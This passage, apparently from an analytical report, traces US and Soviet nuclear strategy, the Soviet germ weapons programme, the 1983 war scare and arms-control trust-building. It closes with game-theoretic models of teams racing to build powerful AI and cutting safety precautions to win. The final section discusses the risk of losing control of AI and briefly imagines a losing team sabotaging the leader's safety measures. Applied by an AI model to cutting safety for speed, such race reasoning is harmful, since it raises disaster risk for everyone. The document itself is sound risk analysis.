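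On the day he approved the hydrogen bomb, Truman ordered a review of American strategy. *ISSA Proceedings 1998* (1998) identifies this review as the origin of the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, which Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of planning, wrote with a small group of officials in the spring of 1950. They expected the Soviet Union to be able to do serious damage to the United States by 1954, and warned that two large atomic forces might prove "an incitement to war", since whichever side struck first could hope to disarm the other. They still advised against attacking the Soviet Union.

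Their first reason was military. Atomic bombs alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and a long war would destroy much of what the United States wanted to protect in Europe. In the earlier illustration of Fearon's condition for preventive war, the prize was worth 10 over all periods, and the declining side attacked because it lost only 2 by fighting. If its losses were 5 instead, attacking would leave it with 1. It would get as much by keeping the peace, even if it lost everything from the next period on, so it would have no reason to attack.

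But the number of American bombs rose to about 300 in 1950 and nearly 1,200 in 1953, roughly ten times the Soviet number. The United States did become somewhat readier to attack in these years, when Eisenhower wrote his letter and the study group made its proposal, but weakness had not been the only obstacle. The Soviet Union could now hit back, and in 1953 the National Security Council thought that Soviet bombers could do serious damage to the United States if their crews flew one-way missions. Eisenhower was also unsure what he would do with a victory. In 1954 he asked senior officers to picture the whole area from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, with no government and no food.

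NSC 68 also gives moral and political reasons against a surprise attack. It says that such an attack would be repugnant to many Americans, that responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive", and that western Europeans would be even less likely to think the war just. The moral objection was to attacking first, which is narrower than an objection to killing civilians. It is fair to doubt how much this mattered to a government that was preparing to bomb Soviet cities if war came, but the advocates of preventive war kept trying to redefine attack as defence, which they would not have needed to do if nobody cared about attacking first.

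Allies also mattered practically, because American bombers needed bases in Britain. In December 1953 Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, objected to American plans to use atomic weapons immediately in response to a new attack. Dulles (1953) recorded their warning that this might be "morally repellant to most of the world".

The political scientist George Quester has asked why the only country with the bomb did not use it to stop anyone else from getting one. The shortage of bombs seems enough to explain this up to about 1950. After that, moral and political reasons probably mattered more, as did fear of what would happen to Europe.

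The United States could also respond to its decline by arming faster. NSC 68 was a staged plan in the sense used earlier. The West would build up its strength to postpone the day when a surprise attack could tempt Moscow, which would give the Soviet system time to change. Only then would a general settlement be possible. Truman hesitated over the cost until June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval. American military spending then roughly tripled. The plan held, and the dangerous year of 1954 passed without a war. There is no good evidence that Soviet leaders ever planned the unprovoked surprise attack that Americans feared.

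The United States held back from preventive war but gave up most of its restraint on weapons. Nitze's group rejected a promise not to use atomic weapons first, because the United States depended on them to offset Soviet armies. The group also made an exception to its rule against attacking, allowing the United States to strike if a Soviet blow was "on its way or about to be delivered". In 1953 Eisenhower's government decided that in a war it would consider nuclear weapons "to be as available for use as other munitions". Under Secretary of State Walter Bedell Smith (1953) told Eisenhower that the State and Defense Departments could not agree on what this meant.

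### How many plans became one

During the 1950s, each major American command made its own plan for using its nuclear weapons. Several commands might aim at the same target without knowing it, and their bombers could have flown into one another's explosions. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) uses declassified documents to show how the government replaced these plans with a single one.

A secret 1959 study compared attacks on Soviet military targets alone, on cities and industry alone, and on an "optimum mix" of both, and concluded that only the mix would allow the United States to prevail in a nuclear war. In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already called for a single plan that would run as automatically as possible, with little need for communication once war began. The Navy and Army did not want the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's long-range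 bomber force, to control everyone's weapons. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, argued against it to Eisenhower for two hours. But Eisenhower wanted the first strike to be simultaneous and completely integrated, and he gave the task to a new staff under General Thomas Power, the bomber force's commander.

The result was the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, or SIOP-62, which took effect in April 1961. The size of the attack depended mainly on how much warning the United States had. The alert force, which was always ready to launch, would retaliate after a surprise attack, but with enough warning the whole force could strike first.

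| | Alert force, in retaliation | Whole force, striking first |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1,706 | more than 3,200 |
| Targets | 725 | 1,060 |
| Explosive power, in millions of tons of TNT | about 2,100 | 7,847 |
| Estimated deaths in the Soviet Union and China | 175 million | 285 million |

The first two rows come from the documents. Burr takes the last two from the historians Fred Kaplan and David Rosenberg, who read Burke's papers before the Navy closed them again. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) gives a different estimate of 108 million Soviet, 104 million Chinese and 2.3 million Polish dead. All these figures are probably too low, because the planners counted blast damage and largely ignored fire.

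The plan used the same target list for a first strike and for retaliation, so many weapons fired in retaliation would have hit airfields that the bombers had already left. It also made little distinction between communist countries that had joined the war and those that had not. General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marines, asked Power whether the plan could leave out China if it was not fighting. Power reportedly said he hoped nobody would think of it, "because it would really screw up the plan". Shoup was the only one at the meeting to say that killing millions of Chinese in somebody else's war "is not the American way".

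### Why the plan was so large

Much of the plan's size came from the planners' wish to be certain. Each weapon had about a 75% chance of reaching its target. If the chances are independent, two weapons give a 94% chance that at least one arrives, and three give 98%. For about two hundred of the most important targets, the planners wanted a 97% chance, which required three weapons per target. On average, 2.2 of the three would arrive, though one would have been enough. York, the Pentagon's head of research at the time, told the new secretary of defence, Robert McNamara, that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90% to 70% would halve the force, while raising it to 99% would double it.

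Twining had written that any error in such a vital matter should be "on the safe side". This resembles Groves's reasoning about a German bomb, but here caution increased the planned destruction at every step. The plan's standards required three 80-kiloton bombs for a city like Nagasaki, although a single 22-kiloton bomb had destroyed Nagasaki itself.

Fear was only part of the explanation. The plan's high damage requirements also justified more bombers and missiles for the Air Force, and Rosenberg thinks the Air Force's power in Washington did much to shape the plan. Eisenhower came to suspect something similar after his science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, inspected the planners' work in November 1960. Eisenhower told an aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me", but with two months left in office, he let it go ahead.

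But the need for speed was real, because the bombers stood in the open on a limited number of bases and a Soviet missile could reach them in half an hour. According to Kaplan, an adviser to Eisenhower named Robert Sprague watched a practice alert in 1957 and found that no bomber could take off within the six hours of warning he thought likely. General Curtis LeMay, who had commanded the force until July of that year, was not worried. He told Sprague that American reconnaissance planes would see Soviet bombers gathering and that he would destroy them before they took off. Sprague objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay replied that it was his own policy. LeMay was planning to act on what Schelling called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

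Burke argued that no first strike would prevent serious damage to American cities, because the United States did not know where all the Soviet missiles were. In 1960 he was right that it did not know. American forecasters had predicted hundreds of missiles, but satellite photographs showed in 1961 that there were only a handful.

### Weapons that could wait

Albert Wohlstetter was a mathematician at RAND, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. He had been studying the vulnerability of bombers since the early 1950s. In "The Delicate Balance of Terror" (1959), he argued that owning many nuclear weapons does not by itself deter an attack. To deter one, enough of the weapons must be able to survive it, receive the order to fire, reach the enemy's territory, get through its defences and destroy their targets. A powerful force that is easy to destroy might even invite an attack.

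The earlier arithmetic of staged plans shows what a force that survives is worth. Let $s$ be the planner's chance of success after absorbing a first strike. Waiting then succeeds with probability

$$0.9(1-q) + sq$$

where $q$ is the chance that the rival strikes first. Acting at once succeeds half the time, as before. If $s$ is 0.5, waiting is at least as good as acting even when the rival is certain to strike. A secure second strike raises $s$, and beyond that point no amount of fear is a reason to hurry.

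The Navy's Polaris submarine, which carried 16 missiles and could stay hidden underwater for weeks, went on its first patrol in November 1960. From late 1962 the Air Force began putting Minuteman missiles into underground concrete silos. Schelling added that each side should want its rival's weapons to be safe too, since a rival whose weapons cannot be destroyed has no need to fire them in a panic. He preferred weapons that could threaten cities but not other missiles, although this made safety depend on leaving both populations exposed. Polaris was such a weapon because its missiles were too inaccurate to hit a protected missile.

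Two things limited the effect. First, SIOP-62 included the submarines in the same single strike as the bombers, so their crews had orders not to wait, even though their missiles could be held back. Second, the Soviet Union had nothing comparable. Its few long-range missiles stood on open pads and took hours to prepare, which gave Soviet leaders good reason to fear an American first strike. They did not have a large protected force until the second half of the 1960s.

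Not everyone in Wohlstetter's tradition concluded that keeping weapons safe from attack was enough. In his critical essay *Tailors to the Emperor*, Bacevich argues that Wohlstetter's followers regarded any defensive position as inadequate or about to become so. This argument has some merit, because a force is secure only until the rival finds a way to attack it, and both sides kept looking for one.

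### Kennedy's options and their limits

McNamara visited Power's headquarters in February 1961, two weeks after taking office, and thought the expected fallout "fantastic". President Kennedy and his advisers wanted options in between doing nothing and destroying everything. The next version of the plan, SIOP-63, let the president attack military targets without attacking cities, and let him hold back strikes on particular countries. The planners had resisted this, arguing that leaving out any category of target would weaken the rest.

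The smaller options were also dangerous. In September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the White House aide Carl Kaysen proposed an alternative to SIOP-62. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961) summarises it as a small, well-coordinated surprise attack on the Soviet Union's long-range nuclear forces. It would have killed far fewer people than SIOP-62, which made it easier to imagine a president ordering it. The discovery that the Soviet Union had few missiles had made such an attack look feasible for the first time. Kennedy did not adopt it as policy.

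The new plan changed less than its designers had hoped. One insider called its options "five choices for massive retaliation", and the National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) describes the plan as still "massively destructive". According to the Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018), military planners who reviewed their guidance in 1964 kept a requirement of 95% damage to the most important nuclear targets, as well as the option of destroying the Soviet Union as a "viable" society. The plan's basic structure lasted until the late 1970s, and the option to strike first never disappeared.

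In October 1962, when Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba, the United States had several thousand nuclear weapons that could reach Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union had at most a few hundred that could reach the United States. The Joint Chiefs recommended bombing the missile sites. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead, because he could not be sure that a war would stop at Cuba or that an American strike would destroy every Soviet weapon.

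## Two Soviet–American attempts at restraint: germ weapons and missiles, 1969–1991

By about 1970, the Soviet Union had enough protected missiles to retaliate after an American first strike, so neither superpower could expect to disarm the other. Over the next two decades they twice agreed to give up a whole class of weapons. In 1972 they signed a ban on biological weapons, which use germs or toxins to cause disease. The treaty did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly enlarged its programme. In 1987 they agreed to destroy their medium-range land-based missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it.

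### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. The country would lose little by holding back even if the Soviet Union did not, so $L$ was small in the earlier formula for how much trust restraint requires. American nuclear weapons could already deter an attack, and germs act slowly and may drift back over the side that releases them. Officials also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972 without waiting for a treaty to take effect.

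Britain had meanwhile proposed a ban. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, recounts that the Soviet Union opposed the idea at first and accepted it in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators then deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site checks. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the kind of veto that Baruch had refused to allow in 1946.

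Even inspectors would have struggled, because a vaccine factory can use the same equipment to grow germs for weapons. This is an extreme case of Jervis's problem of telling offensive arms from defensive ones.

### What the Soviet Union built

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership under Leonid Brezhnev approved a huge expansion of its own programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) puts the programme's staff at 65,000. A supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran its most secret part, which used genetic engineering to create new strains of disease-causing germs.

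The whole Soviet germ weapons programme had 40 to 50 facilities and a test island in the Aral Sea, according to Leitenberg. Seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of germ agents within a year if the government expected a major war with the United States. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them, though its stocks were still ordinary strains. Its bombers could have used germ weapons against Europe or China, but the only part of the United States they could reach was Alaska.

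In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the plant, but they had no right to inspect it, and some Western scientists found the Soviet account plausible. The question stayed open until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's party chief in 1979, admitted that the military was responsible. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

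### Did Soviet leaders think the Americans were cheating?

The Soviets had some reason to doubt Nixon's 1969 announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. They continued after the announcement, using a double agent to tell the Soviets that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The Soviet Union decided to expand its own programme about six months later.

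Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 book that the deception may have led to "the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax, as quoted in Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He had interviewed former Politburo staff, diplomats and weapons scientists, and the Central Committee papers available to him contain no mention of it.

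Those papers are weak evidence, because they begin in 1986, fifteen years after the decision. Leitenberg's better arguments are that the Soviet Union started its programme in 1928, when no other country had one, and continued it for two decades after 1971 without its spies ever locating an American site. Both positions could be right, since the deception could have increased anthrax production without causing the decision to cheat.

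People lower down did believe in an American programme. Ken Alibek, the deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed in it until December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found them abandoned or converted. Inspections could have corrected his mistake twenty years earlier. They would also have exposed the Soviet programme, which is probably why his government did not want them.

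### The fear of a surprise attack

Soviet leaders had more to fear from missiles. Many had lived through Hitler's surprise invasion in 1941. In a May 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), KGB head Yuri Andropov told his officers that their main objective was to detect preparations for a nuclear strike. This effort became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983, Moscow sent KGB stations abroad a list of signs to look for, including the amount of blood in blood banks and the activities of church leaders. Officers had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Schelling had warned that systems like this raise more false alarms.

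New American weapons made the fear more reasonable. The MX and Trident D-5 missiles would be accurate enough to hit protected Soviet missiles. President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield announced in March 1983, might stop the few that survived such a strike. The United States would begin basing Pershing II missiles in West Germany at the end of that year. Andropov thought they could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for missiles from America. Together these weapons threatened to take away the Soviet Union's secure second strike.

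Andropov told East Germany's security minister in July 1981 that the United States wanted superiority so that it could "check" the Soviet Union and then declare checkmate without a war. The National Security Archive takes the conversation as a sign that he thought an attack possible, but Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, reads it the opposite way. Miles's reading fits better because Andropov also said that the Americans were not willing to start a war. He seems to have feared what a stronger America could demand in peacetime, as the declining side does in Fearon's model.

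He was partly right. The Reagan administration wanted weapons that would let it fight and win a nuclear war, but nobody has found an American plan to start one, and the shield never came close to working.

### Able Archer

NATO held an exercise called Able Archer every year to practise its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November. Its new features included moving imaginary forces through each stage of alert and having some aircraft crews practise with dummy warheads. It followed an airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

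In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent body, reviewed the Soviet reaction to the 1983 exercise, using more than 75 interviews and hundreds of documents. Jones, Blanton and Harper published the board's report in *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (2015) after a twelve-year effort to have it declassified. The board found that Soviet forces had moved nuclear weapons from storage to combat units by helicopter and had grounded all flights for a week except those gathering intelligence. It concluded that the exercise might unintentionally have put US–Soviet relations "on a hair trigger".

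General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and decided not to recommend an American alert in response. The board thought he had made the right decision, but by instinct rather than because anyone had told him what the Soviet alert might mean. In 2021 the State Department published a 1989 letter in which Perroots wrote that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". The National Security Archive (2025) reported that the department removed the letter from its official history after an appeals court upheld the CIA's refusal to release the original.

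Miles argues that the world was nowhere near war. The claim that the Kremlin expected an attack comes mainly from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Miles looked instead at Soviet and East European archives. RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and its designers did not settle their list of 292 warning signs until 1986. The Czechoslovak military's report on Able Archer is barely over a page long and shows no alarm. The Politburo's next two meetings dealt mostly with domestic matters. The Soviet alert ended on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. Miles also points to a night that September when Soviet satellites signalled incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, and the General Staff accepted his word immediately. The historian Vojtech Mastny also doubts that war was close.

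Miles is convincing about the top leaders, who are unlikely to have ended an alert just as the danger they feared was due to arrive. His evidence is weaker for the air force units in East Germany and Poland, and he wrote before Perroots's letter came out. The National Security Archive, which takes the scare much more seriously than Miles does, also says there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. The remaining question, which Perroots raised, is what those units would have done if American forces had gone on alert too.

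The advisory board harshly criticized American analysts for assuming that Soviet leaders must know the United States would not start a war. Acheson and Connally had made the same mistake about the NATO treaty in 1949. Reagan took the Soviets' fear more seriously, writing in his diary on 18 November that they were so "paranoid about being attacked" that he ought to tell them nobody intended it. His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later remembered him dismissing the fear as either paranoia or a pretence, but the diary is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time. After reading further reports the next year, Reagan wanted to meet Soviet leaders "face to face" (National Security Archive, 2013).

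### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. That August he stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans called this propaganda and went on testing. Gorbachev extended the pause several times before Soviet tests resumed in February 1987.

In October 1986 Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik, Iceland, and nearly agreed to abolish all their nuclear weapons within ten years. The talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on the missile shield to laboratories. Reagan offered to share the shield once it worked. Gorbachev answered that the Americans would not even share equipment for dairies. The offer illustrated the commitment problem, since the United States would have had to keep its promise after it no longer needed Soviet consent.

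In February 1987 Gorbachev agreed to a separate deal on medium-range missiles without requiring limits on the American missile shield, as the physicist Andrei Sakharov had been urging. Gorbachev and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty that December. It covered all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched the destruction and made visits at short notice. Each side also kept a permanent team at the gate of one of the other's missile factories.

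The Soviet Union had already accepted another kind of inspection in September 1986, when 35 countries agreed in Stockholm to announce large military exercises at least 42 days ahead and to let one another inspect them. The agreement covered troop movements rather than command exercises such as Able Archer, but it directly addressed the fear that an exercise might hide an attack.

In December 1988, Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks, whatever the West did. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Two months later the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan.

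### Why some gestures are believed

Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, modelled how a side that wants only safety can prove it. A gesture is informative only if a hostile side would lose too much by imitating it. Kydd's main result is that reassurance works if trustworthy sides are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual restraint.

In a simplified version using the two games from the start of this report, a secure side has the payoffs of the stag hunt and a hostile side has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each side thinks the other is 30% likely to be secure. If they played once, even a secure side would race, because restraint in that stag hunt requires at least a 50% chance that the other side will also hold back.

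The two sides now play twice. In the first round, the payoffs are multiplied by $s$, the size of the gesture. Each side sees what the other did, and then they play the full game. Suppose everyone expects secure sides to show restraint in the first round and hostile sides to race. In the second round, secure sides show restraint only if both sides did so in the first. These expectations hold if neither kind of side would do better by copying the other.

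When $s = 1$, a secure side that restrains itself has a 30% chance of meeting another secure side, which gives it 4 + 4. Otherwise its rival exploits it once and then both race, which gives it 1 + 2. The average is 4.5. Racing from the start would give it 3 + 2 against a secure rival and 2 + 2 otherwise, which averages 4.3, so it restrains itself.

A hostile side that fakes restraint to exploit its rival later gets either 3 + 4 or 1 + 2, an average of 4.2. If it races from the start, it gets either 4 + 2 or 2 + 2, an average of 4.6, so it has no reason to fake restraint. The next table shows the same calculation for a smaller and a larger gesture.

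| Size of gesture | Secure side: restrain or race first | Hostile side: fake restraint or race first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.98 or 2.46 | 2.92 or 2.52 | Both kinds make the gesture, so it proves nothing |
| 1 | 4.5 or 4.3 | 4.2 or 4.6 | Only a secure side makes it |
| 2 | 6.4 or 6.6 | 5.8 or 7.2 | Neither kind dares to make it |

If $p$ is the chance that the other side is secure, and is below one half, the gesture works when

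$$2p < s < \frac{2p}{1-2p}$$

At 30%, the gesture can be any size from 0.6 to 1.5. At 10%, the range is only 0.2 to 0.25, which leaves much less room for error. A smaller gesture is enough where distrust is deep because a hostile side expects the other side to be hostile too, and so has little hope of exploiting it later.

The test pause was too small a gesture by this standard. A hostile Soviet Union could have paused just as easily, because it could resume testing at any time. Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons was similarly weak, since his generals hardly wanted them. Withdrawing the tank divisions was a stronger signal. NATO had always feared that they would lead an invasion, so a government planning one would have lost far more by withdrawing them than a government that only wanted to defend itself.

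Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, offers another explanation, based on nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States during the Cold War. He argues that American officials believed a signal when Soviet leaders risked their own political survival to send it. The 1988 cuts fit this explanation too, because they were unpopular with the army, and the chief of the General Staff left his post the same week.

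In 1962, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to build trust in steps. One side would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule whatever the reply, and invite the other to respond with a concession of its own choosing. The other side should be able to check each step, and no step should weaken the first side's ability to retaliate. If the rival responded, the first side would take larger steps. Osgood's early steps may require too little sacrifice to prove anything in Kydd's model, but he relied on persistence, which might require more sacrifice than a bluffer would accept.

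President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would stop testing in the atmosphere as long as others did. A treaty banning such tests followed within two months. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush said that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar cuts. Both men acted without waiting for a treaty. Besides wanting to reassure the other side, they feared losing track of Soviet weapons as the Soviet Union broke up.

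### Trust or economic decline?

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the Soviet Union gave up the race because it could no longer afford to compete. Its growth had slowed since the 1970s, its military took a far larger share of output than America's did, and it was cut off from the international production networks that were making Western firms more efficient. In their account, even conservative officials and generals saw the need for cuts. Robert English, a historian of Soviet ideas, replies that Andropov faced much the same decline and kept racing, so it mattered that Gorbachev and his advisers no longer saw the West as a mortal enemy.

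Decline alone does not easily explain restraint, because a declining side in Fearon's model has a reason to attack. Attacking was not an option for the Soviet Union, since a nuclear war would have destroyed it. But its own nuclear weapons let it pull back its tanks without inviting an invasion, so $L$ stayed small. Meanwhile, the cost of racing raised $G$, the gain from mutual restraint over racing. If $L$ is 1 and $G$ rises from 1 to 3, the trust that restraint requires falls from 50% to 25%. Together, decline and reassurance meant that Gorbachev needed less trust than Brezhnev would have ten years earlier.

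Brooks and Wohlforth explain Soviet behaviour better than American behaviour, because the United States was not in decline and had to decide whether to believe Gorbachev. Those who credit American firmness point out that the 1987 treaty was close to Reagan's 1981 offer, which the Soviet Union refused because the new American missiles were not yet in Europe. Firmness seems to explain the treaty's terms, but it does not explain the troop cuts, which nobody had forced Gorbachev to offer.

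Trust can also explain only part of why the United States signed the missile treaty, because broader trust came later. Gorbachev made his largest concessions a year or more after the treaty, and when Bush took office in January 1989 he paused to review whether the Soviet change was real. The United States had signed because it could check compliance.

The germ programme is a good test of this, because Gorbachev continued it while destroying missiles. In October 1989 the director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain and described the work. American and British leaders and officials raised it with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, though Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*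 (2010) describes records in which Soviet leaders discussed how to conceal it. Leitenberg thinks the military was lying to Gorbachev about parts of the programme, and that he was too weak by then to confront the generals.

Despite his lies, inspections under the missile treaty continued until 2001, when they ended on schedule. In September 1992 Russia agreed to open its military germ laboratories as well, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. The three main laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

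## Mathematical models of a race to powerful AI

In 1942, physicists worried that their own bomb might ignite the atmosphere and endanger everyone. Some researchers expect a similar danger from very powerful AI, because its makers might lose control of it. They have built mathematical models to work out how much safety competing teams would give up to finish first. These models show which conclusions follow from which assumptions, but nobody has estimated the numbers in them from an actual race.

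### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model $n$ teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

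The number $\mu$ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If $\mu$ is 0.1, a team that skips all its precautions is certain to beat one that skips none. If $\mu$ is 10, skipping them makes little difference unless the teams are close in capability.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when $e = 0$, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when $e = 1$.

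If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. Armstrong and colleagues thought this case was close to the state of AI research at the time, since organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was.

If one team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning is worth $s$ to it and a rival's victory is worth $s(1-e)$, so it gains the difference, $se$, in those extra cases. But its AI is also more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it $\varepsilon/n$. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

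$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

Safety cannot exceed 1, so the teams take full precautions whenever $\mu$ is at least $en$.

With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and enmity 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both teams choose complete safety and the risk disappears. With five teams and enmity still at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. No team wants a disaster, and each would take full precautions if it were alone.

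### What the teams know about each other

Now suppose each of two teams knows its own capability $x$ but not its rival's, with $\mu$ still at 1. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety at a fixed fraction $k$ of its capability, so its score is $(1-k)x$. If a team lowers its safety by $\varepsilon$, it also beats rivals that are up to $\varepsilon/(1-k)$ more capable. It gains $kxe\varepsilon/(1-k)$ from this but loses $\varepsilon x$, since it would have won with probability $x$ anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives $k = 1/(1+e)$.

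At enmity 1, each team's safety is therefore half its capability. The stronger of two random teams has an average capability of 2/3, so the winner's average safety is 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 2/3. Weak teams take the largest risks because they are unlikely to win otherwise, and stronger teams then have to be less careful to stay ahead.

If everyone's capability is public, only the gap $\Delta$ between the two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, so winning would be worth about $s - \Delta$ to it. Accepting defeat is worth $s(1-e)$. The second team accepts defeat as long as $s$ is no higher than $\Delta/e$, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1.

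A larger lead therefore allows more safety, especially when enmity is low. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 at enmity 1 and 0.6 at enmity 0.5. Plans to get ahead first and be careful later rely on the same reasoning, but in this model the leader gets its lead by luck, without having to take any risks.

The following table gives the chance of disaster for several cases, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

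| Teams | $\mu$ | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

According to the abstract, the danger increases as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. The three authors acknowledge later in the paper that this is too broad. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's, but once they know their own, learning the rival's reduces the risk in the second and third rows and increases it in the last. Knowing the rival's capability reassures a leader that is well ahead but alarms one whose rival is close behind.

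Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to the model. In their version, the team with the higher score is only more likely to win. If a team leads by $d$ points, its chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-md)}$$

where $m$ measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 wins 52% of the time when $m$ is 1, 73% when it is 10 and 88% when it is 20.

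More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety is more likely to change the result. In one example, with enmity at 0.9 and $\mu$ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until $m$ reaches about 6, and more dangerous after that. As luck matters more, two rivals that know they are evenly matched gain less from cutting safety and quickly become more careful. Teams that know only their own capability respond more slowly.

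Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Each team then benefits less from its own precautions, so it takes fewer. In the first row of the table, the 50% risk with no information rises to 75% if both teams' safety levels count equally.

Their historical examples are less convincing. They attribute the American missile build-up after 1958 to a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and suggest that better information might have prevented it. But most of the build-up came after the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four long-range missiles. The United States had only 40 at the time, and more than 1,000 by 1965. Nuclear physicists are a better example. They kept publishing results about fission while a bomb seemed remote, and became secretive around 1940, when it began to look possible. But the war with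 Germany had also begun by then, which would have been reason enough for secrecy.

The information in these models is about how capable a rival is. Inspectors under the 1987 missile treaty instead checked whether a rival was keeping a promise. The models include no promises, so their results about the danger of information are not evidence against such inspections. However, an inspector who visits a laboratory to check its precautions may also learn how close it is to finishing.

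### When a rival's victory seems worse than disaster

Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Fear of destruction alone does not raise a team's enmity above 1. If a disaster would kill everyone, a team that expects its rival to destroy it has an enmity of 1, because it dies either way. Its enmity is above 1 if it thinks it might survive the disaster, expects something worse than death from its rival, or would rather nobody won. If Pearl Buck reported him correctly, Compton preferred Nazi rule to the end of mankind, which puts his enmity far below 1.

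The derivation for teams without information does not require enmity, $e$, to stay below 1. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and $e = 2$, each team chooses a safety level of 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. When capabilities are public, the risk stays at 67%, because a leader whose safety level is below its lead wins even if the second team takes no precautions.

That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the losing team in the model would welcome a disaster but cannot cause one. A real team in that position might try to sabotage the leader's precautions or release a dangerous system of its own.

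### Is the race a stag hunt?

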